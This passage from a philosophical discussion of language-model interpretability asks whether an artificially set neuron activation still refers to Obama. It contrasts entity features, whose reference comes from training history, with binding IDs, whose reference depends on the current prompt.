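Did that occurrence refer to Obama? The researchers had taken the neuron's value from prompts that contained his name, so the occurrence was causally connected to him through those prompts. If a computer fault happened to set the same neuron to the same value, the model would still answer "Michelle", but no prompt about Obama would have caused the activation.

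Even so, this occurrence seems to be about Obama if the usual ones are. A person's memory of their grandmother is still about her when an electrode revives it. The memory's connection to her comes from the past, and a neuron's connection to Obama would likewise come from its training. An entity feature resembles a name in that its history connects it to a particular person.

A binding ID, by contrast, is connected with Bob only within his own story. If the same fault added the ID vector for "1" to a state in an unrelated prompt, the vector wouldn't be about Bob. Its referent, if it has one, depends on what the current prompt introduces and on whether the prompt's writer had anyone in mind.
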